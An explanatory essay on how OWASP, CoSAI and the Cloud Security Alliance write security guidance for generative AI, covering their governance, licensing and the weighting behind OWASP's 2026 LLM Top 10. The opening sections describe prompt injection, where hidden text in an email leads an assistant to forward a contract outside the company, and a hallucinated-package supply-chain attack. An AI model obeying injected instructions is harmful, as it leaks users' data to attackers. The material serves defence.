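# Industry coalitions and open communities that write security guidance for generative AI

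## Who writes security guidance for generative AI, and why?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Many of its business uses run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text or code in reply to an input. After the first mass-market chatbots appeared in late 2022, companies hurried to build LLMs into their products, and the people who had to secure those products found little advice written for them. Three groups outside government have since written much of this guidance, though they can't compel anyone to follow it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community of software security specialists. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project that technology companies sponsor. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a membership association that also runs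 certification schemes.

### Why ordinary software guidance fell short

An assistant that summarises a worker's inbox and can send mail from the worker's account is a simple AI agent, meaning an LLM connected to tools, memory or other software so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Suppose a stranger sends the worker an email that tells the assistant, perhaps in white type on a white background, to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application joins the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the stranger's message into one run of text and passes it to the model. The model may then generate a command to forward the contract, which the application carries out without the stranger needing a password or the worker clicking on anything.

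Security specialists call this prompt injection, which is input that makes an LLM behave in ways its developer did not intend, including instructions hidden in documents or web pages it reads. Cybersecurity Dive reported a real example of the email version, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker steal an organisation's sensitive data just by sending an email. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found the flaw and published their findings after it was fixed.

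Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly thirty years to trick databases into running commands typed into web forms. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained why the standard defence against SQL injection doesn't work for LLMs. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never runs the data as a command. An LLM doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise their own instructions or by marking text from outsiders as untrusted, but neither method stops every attack, and David C thinks it possible that no method ever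 will.

The practical advice is therefore to limit what a successful attack can do. David C recommends that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to send mail from the worker's account, so the assistant should not have that power while it handles a stranger's message. OWASP (2023) had already advised that an application should ask the user before it sends or deletes an email. Both measures make assistants less convenient, since people buy them largely to avoid doing these things themselves.

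According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, most of the protections companies need are conventional, unless they train their own models. The page also includes a short test from the software developer Simon Willison for where the new danger lies. An attacker can steal data through an LLM when the attacker's text can reach the model, the model or a connected agent has access to sensitive data, and one of them can send data out. An assistant that can read and send a user's email meets all three conditions.

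### Lists, controls and standards

This advice takes several forms. One is the risk list, which names things that can go wrong and may rank them. The best known in this field is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose third version came out in August 2026. Prompt injection has headed every version, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) noted that few recorded incidents involve it.

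Developers can use a risk list to learn what to worry about, but auditors need controls, which are specific measures that reduce a risk and can be checked. For example, "The assistant cannot send mail outside the company without the user's approval" is a control because someone can test it. A control catalogue, such as CSA's AI Controls Matrix, is a structured set of controls that an organisation can adopt and be assessed against.

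Formal standards may contain the same kind of advice, but they come from officially recognised organisations that decide by national or member vote: ISO and IEC internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe.

### How the groups began

The OWASP list began with Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security. While looking into LLM vulnerabilities in spring 2023, he found scattered papers and blog posts but very little organised research. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security, he recalls that he summarised the papers with ChatGPT, gave it examples from OWASP's long-running list of web application risks and asked it for a draft in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it, and Williams encouraged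 him.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* (2023), that first version took a weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May 2023. Wilson wanted to reach software developers who were connecting critical systems and data to outside models. Volunteers then replaced the machine-generated draft with their own proposals and voted to narrow them to ten. By October, OWASP counted nearly 500 experts on the team, more than 125 of them active contributors.

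A list of ten risks soon proved too narrow for what people were asking, so during 2024 the volunteers added a governance checklist for security chiefs, a guide to deepfake incidents and a group working on AI agents. In March 2025 the project was renamed the GenAI Security Project, with the Top 10 as one initiative inside it, and the OWASP Foundation's board raised it to "flagship" status, which few OWASP projects hold. OWASP (2025) reported that the project had over 600 contributing experts from more than 130 companies and nearly 8,000 active community members. Those figures are rough at best, because OWASP gives the same numbers for early 2024 in a separate history of the project.

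OWASP has a second flagship AI project, the AI Exchange, which people often confuse with the GenAI Security Project. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch software specialist who also works on formal standards, started it in October 2022, before ChatGPT's public release and half a year before Wilson's weekend. It began as the "AI security and privacy guide" and took its present name a year later. The GenAI Security Project publishes a growing collection of separate documents and covers only generative AI. The AI Exchange is a single, continuously edited reference work, now 383 pages by the count on OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page. It covers security and privacy for every kind of AI, including rule-based systems with no machine learning, and has a formal channel into international and European standards committees. The Top 10, which is deliberately incomplete, is the better starting point for a developer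 who wants a quick sense of the main dangers of LLMs. The Exchange is more useful for working out which threats apply to a particular system and what to do about each.

CSA launched in 2009 to promote good security practice among cloud providers and their customers, and it had built up training courses, certificates and 110 local chapters before turning to AI. In December 2023 it announced an AI Safety Initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) said the initiative aimed to give customers of any size the tools and templates to deploy AI safely and in line with regulation. It also promised professional credentials and certification for organisations. In March 2026 CSA moved this work into a new non-profit, the CSAI Foundation, which focuses mainly on AI agents.

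CoSAI followed in July 2024, hosted by OASIS Open, an established consortium for technical standards and open-source projects. OASIS Open (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as the leading sponsors, along with eight other sponsoring companies. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, wrote that Google had spent a year bringing the coalition together because its 2023 Secure AI Framework needed other firms' cooperation to become usable across the industry. The coalition's first three subjects were the software supply chain behind AI systems, preparing defenders for AI-assisted attacks, and governance.

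The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) says in its charter that it was formed because developers face "a patchwork of guidelines and standards". CoSAI itself added another source of guidance. When it was founded, OWASP's list was about a year old, and CoSAI's founding sponsors included all five companies that had partnered with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) seven months earlier. The charter commits the coalition to avoiding duplication and names CSA among the organisations to work with, but CSA did not announce a seat on CoSAI's technical steering committee until March 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

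### Three kinds of author

The groups differ mainly in who controls the work and what sustains it. OWASP's projects are open communities where volunteers write the guidance and anyone may propose a change. CoSAI is a coalition founded and funded by its sponsoring companies, though outsiders can contribute technical work. CSA is a membership association with a certification business, so its documents also serve as material for exams and audits.

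| Group | Kind of author | Host | Main output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Open community | OWASP Foundation | Top 10 for LLM Applications; guides on generative AI | Open-source licences |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Open community | OWASP Foundation | One reference work on threats and controls for all AI | CC0 1.0: free reuse, no credit required |
| CoSAI | Company coalition | OASIS Open | Papers, frameworks and tools for secure AI development | CC BY 4.0 for documents (credit required); Apache 2.0 for code |
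| CSA | Membership association with a certification business | CSA; since March 2026, its CSAI Foundation | AI Controls Matrix; STAR for AI certification | Launch announcement promised open sharing but named no licence |

These labels overlap in practice. CSA relies on volunteers for its research, the AI Exchange looks for sponsors, and many of OWASP's contributors work for companies that sell security products.

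A government can turn advice into law or make it a condition of a contract, and a formal standards body can claim that national delegations or a recognised membership voted for its text. None of the three groups can do either. But these processes usually take time, so less official groups can publish sooner. OWASP published version 1.1 of its Top 10 five months after approving the project. In IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'*, Scott Clinton, who co-chairs the GenAI Security Project, defended publishing early and revising often. He said company boards are telling their security staff, "We've got to do AI now. So, you have to secure it now." His argument is fair, though a document written quickly by a few hundred self-selected specialists has less claim to represent everyone it affects.

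In practice, people use official and unofficial texts together. To show how serious prompt injection was, David C cited its first place in OWASP's list. For countermeasures, he turned to a formal standard, ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI.

### Security and content safety

The groups also disagree about what counts as a security problem. OWASP's AI Exchange uses a fairly traditional definition, in which security means preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Modification includes manipulating a model's behaviour, so the hostile email counts as a security problem. If the assistant's summary includes a meeting that no one arranged, the worker may be harmed even though nobody attacked the system. Specialists usually treat false, hateful or biased output as a content safety problem, a category that covers harm from a system's output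 whether or not anyone has tampered with the system.

The charter of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) limits its work to security risks such as stolen models, poisoned training data and prompt injection. It excludes misinformation, hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), bias, and hateful or abusive content. It also excludes the use of models to generate malware or phishing messages, although the coalition plans to prepare defenders for AI-assisted attacks. CoSAI seems to regard defending against such attacks as security work, and stopping models from producing the malicious material as a job for others.

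OWASP's scope is broader than CoSAI's. OWASP's 2023 list had an entry on "overreliance", meaning too much trust in what an LLM produces, and the 2025 edition replaced it with one on misinformation. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* includes a scenario in which a company's medical chatbot gives poor information, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court. The entry states that this case needs no malicious attacker, so it would fall outside CoSAI's charter.

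Another scenario in the same entry is much harder to classify. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers can find out which invented names come up most often and publish malicious packages under those names, which developers who trust the assistant then install. This begins as a hallucination, which CoSAI excludes, and ends as an attack on the software supply chain, the first subject CoSAI took up. CoSAI's narrower scope gives security engineers a job they know how to do. But a company that took its whole list of risks from CoSAI could miss failures like the one at Air Canada, which lost a court case after its chatbot gave travellers wrong information.

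## How does an open community decide what to publish?

Anyone can suggest a new subject to the GenAI Security Project, which is partly why it covers a wide range of them. A much smaller group decides which suggestions to take up. OWASP's *Project Governance* sets out the rules, which are adapted from a template that Ross Gardler and Gabriel Hanganu wrote for open-source projects.

### From proposal to published guide

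A security engineer who thinks companies need a guide to the risks of AI agents starts by writing a one- or two-page proposal that lists the goals, planned documents, schedule and people who will do the work. Every proposal should include a version that costs nothing, presumably so that volunteers can go ahead without funding.

The project's core team checks whether the idea fits the project and has enough people supporting it, and may ask for changes. The team aims to finish this review within four weeks, unless the changes need further research. The engineer then submits a final version with firm dates, and the core team and the project's board vote on it. Voting stays open for 72 hours so that people in distant time zones can take part. If a simple majority approves, the proposal becomes an "initiative" led by the engineer. OWASP's *Initiatives* page lists eight of these, on subjects such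 as threat intelligence, data security and AI red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

According to OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, teams develop, review and publish each document in short blocks of work called sprints, typically four. They talk on Slack and write in Google Docs or on GitHub, a site where people store and revise shared files. Newcomers don't have to be OWASP members. They can join at any stage by telling the lead, or read along for a while. The lead reports on progress every two weeks. The finished document names everyone who contributed significantly.

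OWASP published a guide to agent risks quickly but took much longer to produce a list of the main ones. On 15 December 2024 OWASP (2024) announced an initiative on AI agents, with its first two major documents due for review in January and publication in February. An agentic guide was out by 26 February, when Scott Clinton, the project's co-chair, reported that it had already drawn more attention than the Top 10 did at first. He was writing in *Flagship status for two AI projects* (2025), an email thread started by Steve Springett, vice chair of OWASP's global board. The initiative's list of the main risks, a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, appeared in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 people with input to that list, and a board of outside experts evaluated it.

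The formal vote on an initiative takes place before anyone has written the guide. OWASP's general rules require no vote on the finished text, although the volunteers behind the Top 10 for LLM Applications do vote on its entries. An initiative's lead can choose whether to set up an expert review board. In the project's charter, OWASP describes all its research as "peer-reviewed", but the governance rules don't specify how many people must review a document or how independent of its authors they must be. The quality of a guide therefore depends heavily on its lead and on who reviews it.

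### Who holds the votes

The rules divide participants into several layers, and a person can belong to more than one.

| Role | How someone gets it | Binding vote? | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Uses the project's work | No | – |
| Contributor | Contributes something of substance; no selection | No | – |
| Reviewer | Comments on an initiative's drafts | No | – |
| Expert | Brings specialist knowledge and keeps contributing | No | – |
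| Expert review board member | Joins a board that an initiative's lead has chosen to form | No | – |
| Initiative lead | Wins approval for a new initiative | Yes | Two-thirds of the core team, or of the board |
| Core project management team | Leads an initiative, or holds a post by board appointment | Yes | Two-thirds of the board |
| Board of directors | Wins election by the current board and core team | Yes | Two-thirds of the board |

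The project makes most decisions without a vote, using lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set time. Any community member can post a proposal on Slack or submit a change directly, and must allow at least 72 hours for objections. Short, in *OSPO Notes Open Source Governance Who Decides and How*, compares lazy consensus to "speak now or forever hold your peace" and gives 72 hours to a week as the usual window. OWASP's minimum is at the short end of that range, and a volunteer who stays off Slack for a long weekend could miss a decision. If people object and can't agree, the dispute goes to the initiative's lead, then to the core team and finally to the board.

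Questions of strategy or legal standing need a formal vote. Anyone can argue for a side, but only initiative leads, the core team and the board have binding votes. A meeting of the board or the core team needs a quorum of at least 51% of the group, and a simple majority then decides unless the rules specify otherwise. An electronic vote without a meeting needs a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting "no", whereas silence counts as consent under lazy consensus. In a core team of twelve, for example, seven people would make a quorum and four of them could pass a motion, but an electronic vote would need seven in favour.

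Board members serve two-year terms, which OWASP staggers so that they don't all leave at once. A simple majority of the current board and core team elects them. Core team members have no fixed term, though OWASP would like it to be one year. (OWASP's page also lists that one-year term under the board, apparently through a copying error.)

### How open is the project?

Almost anyone can contribute, but a small group controls the project. The board appoints some of the core team, and others, including outsiders, can join by proposing and leading an initiative that the board and core team approve. The board and core team also elect the board. Contributors who are on neither body have no vote on who runs the project, however much they write.

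The board also controls the rules. It can revise them alone at any time, while anyone else's proposed change must go through the core team and then get the board's approval. OWASP's charter calls the project "decentralized", which is a fair description of how the writing gets done, but the board has the final say.

Several of the people who started the project still help run it. OWASP chose the original core team from people who had played key roles in the first Top 10, according to its archived project page. Steve Wilson, who began the list, was still on the board in September 2026, when OWASP (2026) announced the latest version. OWASP's *Scott Clinton* profile lists him as a co-founder, co-chair and board member. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a presentation on the website of the US standards agency NIST, John Sotiropoulos introduced himself as a founding co-lead of the Top 10, a director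 of the project's board and a co-lead of the agentic initiative. A contributor who lost an argument with Sotiropoulos inside that initiative could have appealed to the core team and then to the board, where he was also a director.

Gardler and Hanganu acknowledged the limits of their template, writing that "a meritocracy is not a democracy" (reproduced on the P2P Foundation's *Meritocratic Governance Model* page). People earn a vote through their work, and those with votes should represent those who haven't earned one yet. But in their version, everyone who can make decisions has equal authority. OWASP started from this template but added a board that can overrule the core team, so its structure is more hierarchical.

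This design has good reasons behind it. A guide to fast-moving technology loses value if it must wait for hundreds of people to approve it, and OWASP published its first agentic guide in little more than two months. Staggered terms and long-serving founders keep experienced people in charge when volunteers leave. Requiring participants to earn a vote also protects the project from capture. Joining OWASP's Slack workspace is easy, so if every participant could vote, a company with a product to promote could sign up fifty employees the week before an election.

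The protection is partial because the rules do not limit how many core team members may share an employer. OWASP's *Core Team Member* page profiles two people from SAP and others from companies including Salesforce and the security firms Zenity and Cybeats. Under OWASP's general policy, people hold leadership roles as individuals, so none of these members formally represents an employer.

The drawback is weak accountability to the people who do the work and the people who rely on it. The research paper *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) argues that control by a single leader probably suits a software project's early stages, but that ownership by a founder becomes harder to justify as the project grows in importance to society. The GenAI Security Project has written rules and a board, so no founder owns it. The concern still applies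 in a milder form, now that David C, a government specialist, cites the Top 10.

The project's hundreds of active volunteers are a fairer comparison for its few voters than its whole following, which OWASP put at more than 30,000 members in September 2026. When Clinton gave a total of more than 10,000 in early 2025, he was counting people on Slack, LinkedIn and the newsletter list, and nobody would expect newsletter readers to elect a board. Letting credited contributors elect even one or two directors would give them a say in running the project without slowing the guides down.

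### The AI Exchange's editors

OWASP's other flagship AI project, the AI Exchange, works more like an encyclopedia with a small editorial team. Under OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, the project should avoid separate publications unless it really needs them, so most changes have no final vote or publication date.

Anyone can suggest an edit through a link on each page, raise an issue on GitHub or write to the leaders. People must apply to become authors. Accepted authors work in a closed Slack channel, while everyone else can join a public one. On its contributor page, OWASP names a leadership team of three: Aruneesh Salhotra of Zenjin AI, Behnaz Karimi of Accenture and the founder, Rob van der Veer, who works at Software Improvement Group.

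The same page credits 83 people from 25 countries and usually notes what each one did. Some wrote substantial sections, one added a clause on tamper-evident logs, and another improved the design of the contributor page. Readers can see how much of the work comes from a few people, which makes the Exchange's headcount easier to interpret than the GenAI project's totals. The two communities also overlap. Sotiropoulos is on the Exchange's list, and so is Sonu Kumar, who now co-leads the GenAI project's agentic initiative.

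The Exchange is more open to corrections than the GenAI project, because anyone can propose a change to any paragraph at any time, without waiting for the next edition. But its authors hold their discussions in private, whereas the GenAI project's agentic initiative holds an open meeting every Monday, according to OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page. The Exchange's charter contains no voting rules, quorum or terms of office. A small team of editors can keep a long text consistent, which a succession of separate volunteer groups probably couldn't, but contributors who disagree with the editors have less written procedure to rely on.

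The Exchange has clear rules for contributors. They should not advertise commercial products, and they must disclose any connection to a tool or article they recommend. They must also label any substantial use of AI and explain what they used it for. Wilson's ChatGPT draft of the Top 10 would need such a label today.

### Licences and the right to contribute

The GenAI Security Project publishes its documents by default under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA 4.0). A consultant may adapt one of its guides and sell the result, but must credit the project and release the adapted version on the same terms. A company that adapts a guide only for its own staff doesn't have to release its version. For software, the project prefers the BSD, MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let people reuse the code in products that are not open source.

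The AI Exchange uses CC0, which gives up as many of the authors' rights as the law allows. The same consultant could copy whole pages of the Exchange into a paid product without naming the source, though the project would like a credit. The share-alike condition on the GenAI guides helps keep improved versions free for others, but it is inconvenient for organisations that sell their own copyrighted documents. Those organisations include formal standards bodies, and the Exchange's authors want those bodies to reuse their text.

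OWASP also has to know that contributors have the right to give away what they submit. Many organisations ask people and companies to sign a contributor licence agreement, which sets the legal terms for the text or code they contribute, but the GenAI Security Project doesn't. Contributing automatically gives the project permanent permission to publish the material under an open licence, and the project assumes that the contributor owns the necessary rights. That assumption may be wrong for people who write about security as part of their jobs, because in many countries employers own what their staff write at work.

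This arrangement seems to conflict with OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), which requires all projects to use a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors confirm that the work is their own or that they have permission to submit it. Projects that already had a suitable agreement are exempt, but the GenAI project has none. In *Travel and policies are available for public review* (May 2025), OWASP's director, Andrew van der Stock, called for a fuller policy on AI-generated contributions and listed certificates and licence agreements among the things to look at. The gap matters more as people copy the guides into training courses and products, because one disputed passage could then affect everyone who reused it.

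### What the OWASP Foundation adds

Neither project is a legal entity. The OWASP Foundation, a US non-profit, holds their money, signs their contracts and owns the OWASP name. It also sets policies that their leaders must follow, and can remove leaders who break them. OWASP's *Global Board*, which is separate from the GenAI project's own board, has seven elected members who serve two-year terms and usually meet in public once a month. It approves the foundation's budget and, at its *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026), discussed tracking the GenAI project's income and spending separately because the project was raising and spending larger amounts.

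GenAI contributors have an indirect form of democratic control, because they can join OWASP as individual members and vote for the global board that oversees the project. People with free memberships can't vote, and neither can leaders who aren't members, according to slides OWASP presented in 2024. Few eligible members seem to vote. A proposal to change the voting method, in OWASP's *Board Director's Policy, Anti-Trust Policy, and Commitment Agreement*, mentions "the often low voter turnout in most OWASP elections". The global board also tends to leave daily business to others. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), van der Veer asked it to speed up approval of a new project for coordinating AI security groups. Springett welcomed the idea but replied that OWASP's staff were handling the setup.

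OWASP Foundation staff can be slow to decide on new projects. In *No reaction when submitting projects*, Curiel (2026) complained of waiting about three months for a decision. Starr Brown, who manages the approvals, said that long AI-written proposals and "AI slop" had "buried" the staff. One complaint does not establish a typical wait, but it suggests an advantage of the GenAI project's structure. Someone with an idea about AI security can avoid the foundation's queue by proposing an initiative inside the existing project, where the core team aims to finish its review in four weeks.

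Flagship status adds prestige, but it is weak evidence of quality. OWASP's draft *Project Handbook* uses the levels "incubator", "lab" and "production" for a project's maturity, and "flagship" for its strategic importance to OWASP. In February 2025, Springett asked OWASP's project committee to consider both AI projects for flagship status. At the time, the GenAI project was at the lab level and the AI Exchange was still an incubator, the lowest of the three maturity levels.

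The committee declined to make a recommendation. Björn Kimminich replied on its behalf that only the global board could decide, because the committee lacked insight into the "strategic or political factors" involved. Springett pointed out that evaluating such requests was part of the committee's charter, then said he would take the motion to the board himself. A month later, in the press release on the GenAI project's promotion, van der Stock said that flagship projects must be mature and that the board votes only "after a thorough evaluation". The board may well have done its own evaluation, but the committee that normally assesses projects had left the decision to it. The flagship label doesn't show that anyone had checked the guidance for accuracy.

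Control of the name may be the foundation's strongest hold over its projects. Under the draft handbook, leaders who fall out with OWASP can copy their work and continue elsewhere, but they must leave the original project and its name behind. The open licences make the text easy to copy, but getting people to read the copy would be harder. After putting the proposed project on GitHub without OWASP's backing, Curiel found that "simply publishing something on GitHub won't attract attention on its own".

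## How does OWASP rank the risks in its Top 10 for LLM applications?

OWASP's volunteers ordered the first two editions of the Top 10 for LLM Applications by voting. For the third, published in August 2026, the project also counted real-world incidents. The vote and the count agreed on some risks, but prompt injection, which voters ranked first, would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP kept it first, so readers who rely on the ranking need to know how the project combined the two.

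### The 2023 and 2025 editions

In 2023, volunteers spent about a month proposing threats and wrote up 43 of them, according to the introduction to the first edition of OWASP's list. They then voted in several rounds to narrow the 43 to ten. Small teams revised those ten entries, and OWASP opened the drafts to public review.

Volunteers also ranked the 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, by vote alone. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI agents, traced how the entries changed. Model denial of service became "unbounded consumption", which also covers runaway costs and absorbed the old entry on model theft. Insecure plugin design lost its entry, and its contents moved to the entries on excessive agency and supply chain. These changes made room for two new entries, one on leaks of the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and one on weaknesses in the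 searchable stores from which many applications fetch text for a model to read. OWASP says in its introduction that the community had asked for both.

Redrawing categories can change a ranking even if nobody changes their mind, because a broad entry can collect votes from people with different concerns. Someone worried about model theft could vote for it by name in 2023, but must now vote for unbounded consumption, along with people worried about overloaded servers and large bills.

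### What changed in 2026

Cyber Security News names Steve Wilson, who started the list, and Rock Lambros as leads of the 2026 edition, which OWASP's website dates 3 August. The security company Citadelo counts 122 pages, up from 46 in the previous edition, but none of the categories is wholly new. For example, the project put attacks hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, OWASP thought that adding thin entries would have fragmented the list for no gain.

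| Risk (2026 name) | What goes wrong | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches people who should not have it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
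| Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or the model to change its behaviour | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts a service or a budget, or lets someone copy the model | 4 and 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on false output | 9 | 9 | 7 |
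| Hidden context exposure | Instructions or other material hidden from the user leak out | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the store that an application searches for relevant text | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, while improper output handling fell the most, even though the project widened the scope of that entry. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the drop was relative, because the risks above it had become more urgent.

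For the new incident record, the project gathered 7,714 reports from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built automated classifiers to sort the reports, and that 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not count towards any category.

The word "incident" fits some of this material only loosely. A vulnerability database lists software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot, can appear there without a single known victim. A harm database records harmful events, which may have involved no attacker and no flaw that a programmer could fix. Combining the two gives the project more data, but the total doesn't measure how often LLM applications get attacked.

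The project gave the practitioners' vote about 75% of the weight and the incident data about 25%. According to ReversingLabs, its leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They said the incident data could still move an entry "by a tier" where it differed widely from the vote. This caution seems sensible for a first attempt, given how mixed the incident records are, but the choice of weights is also a judgement, and the ranking depends heavily on it.

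The table cannot show how much the incidents affected the ranking, because voters' opinions and the scope of the entries also changed between editions. For example, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent security firm Zenity, said in OWASP's press release that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. If so, the new data did little to raise that risk's rank, since the voters alone would have put it in roughly the same place.

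### Does the arithmetic work?

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a detailed account by a company that sells application security tools, gives the two weights but not the quantities the project multiplied by them. ReversingLabs doesn't give those quantities either. The project might have averaged each risk's rank in the vote with its rank in the incidents, or it might have combined scores, such as each risk's share of the votes and of the incidents.

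Averaging the ranks is the simplest method, but it almost certainly doesn't produce the published order. The ranks in the next table are illustrative, not OWASP's own, but they fit the published descriptions. Prompt injection came first in the vote and outside the top ten on incidents, while misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top on incidents. The other two risks had similar ranks in both.

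| Risk | Vote rank (illustrative) | Incident rank (illustrative) | 75/25 average | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.00 | 7 |

Prompt injection's average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, which puts it third among these four. Other plausible figures give much the same result. Even if its incident rank were eleventh, the best it can have been, its average would fall only to 3.5, and sensitive information disclosure would still rank above it by coming third or better in both rankings. With the figures in the table, the vote would need about 91% of the weight, not 75%, to keep prompt injection first.

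Combining scores could produce the published order because scores, unlike ranks, preserve the size of a lead. If the vote has three times the weight of the incidents, a risk stays ahead when its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. Suppose, again for illustration, that prompt injection scored 100 out of 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while sensitive information disclosure scored 70 and 90. Prompt injection would narrowly come first, with a total of 76.25 to 75. If sensitive information disclosure had scored 75 in the vote, it would have come first instead.

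So the published ranking fits a 75/25 weighting only if prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin or the project used a less obvious formula. The other possibility is that the editors adjusted the result. The project explains the low incident count by saying that strong defences keep incidents out of the databases, and Invicti calls this the main reason prompt injection kept its place. But the project's leaders told ReversingLabs that the balance between vote and incidents determined every final rank. If the leaders are right, the explanation had no effect on the ranking, and OWASP offers it only to account for the mismatch. The scores for each risk would show how the ranking was decided.

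### Do strong defences explain the low count?

OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". In a passage of the document quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the project argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this reasoning, the public count understates the risk of injection, which companies are spending substantial sums to prevent.

Defences can have this effect in a laboratory. Maiorano (2026) ran automated attacks against four simulated LLM services: one with no defences, one that only refused suspicious requests, one that only limited usage, and one with a full set of protections. Over ten repetitions, the refusal defence alone removed all the jailbreak findings in OWASP's prompt injection category. Anyone who counted only successful attacks on the protected service would have thought the risk was absent, though the same attacks worked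 on the unprotected one. This shows that OWASP's explanation is possible, but not that real companies' defences are good enough to push prompt injection out of the top ten. A service that stops one set of automated attacks may still fail against a patient human attacker.

OWASP's own specialists are fairly pessimistic about those defences. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, detection is probably not what has kept incidents so rare.

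Excessive agency by all accounts ranked high in the incident record, which weakens the argument that prompt injection goes unrecorded because companies limit what a fooled model can do. Those limits could keep injections out of incident databases, since an injection that achieves nothing probably won't be recorded. But they are also the main remedy for excessive agency, so if they worked well enough to hide prompt injection, excessive agency should be rare too.

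There are several other explanations for the low count, and some of them look stronger to me than OWASP's.

The classifiers may have labelled injection attacks by their consequences. When the email assistant reads a hidden instruction and forwards a contract to a stranger, the instruction is prompt injection, the assistant's power to send mail without approval is excessive agency, and the leaked contract is sensitive information disclosure. If each report gets one label, a classifier has to choose, and the person who wrote the report may have known only that the contract leaked. A diagram in OWASP's 2026 document makes the same distinction by arranging the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle and the final harms at the centre. Reports of damage would tend to be labelled with the risks at the centre.

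The choice of databases probably also favors the supply chain entry. Vulnerability databases work best for a flaw in a named product that the maker can fix in the next version, and flaws in widely used software packages fit that description much better than injection attacks do. Many injection attacks exploit an application that one company built for itself, and no update fully removes the weakness.

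Companies may also keep successful attacks quiet, and some never notice them. European law is unlikely to fill this gap in reporting soon. Constantin (2026), writing about the new list for The Next Web, observed that the EU's newest reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, was "aimed elsewhere". The public count understates the danger whether defences are stopping attacks or failing without anyone hearing about it. Invicti tells its readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working", but the count alone cannot establish this.

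The 1,075 unsorted reports could also change the ranking. The classified incidents average about 553 for each of the twelve categories. They are surely spread unevenly, but there are enough unsorted reports to move a low-ranking category up several places if many of them involve injection attacks. Many might, since vendors often describe what a flaw exposed without explaining how the attack worked.

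Finally, prompt injection may be less common than specialists think. Criminals who can steal a password or find an unprotected database have little reason to learn a new technique.

OWASP's explanation, as worded, is very hard to disprove, because a high count would be evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count is taken as evidence that people are fighting it. The same argument could defend almost any low-ranking risk. For instance, improper output handling fell to tenth even though web developers have spent decades learning to handle untrusted output safely.

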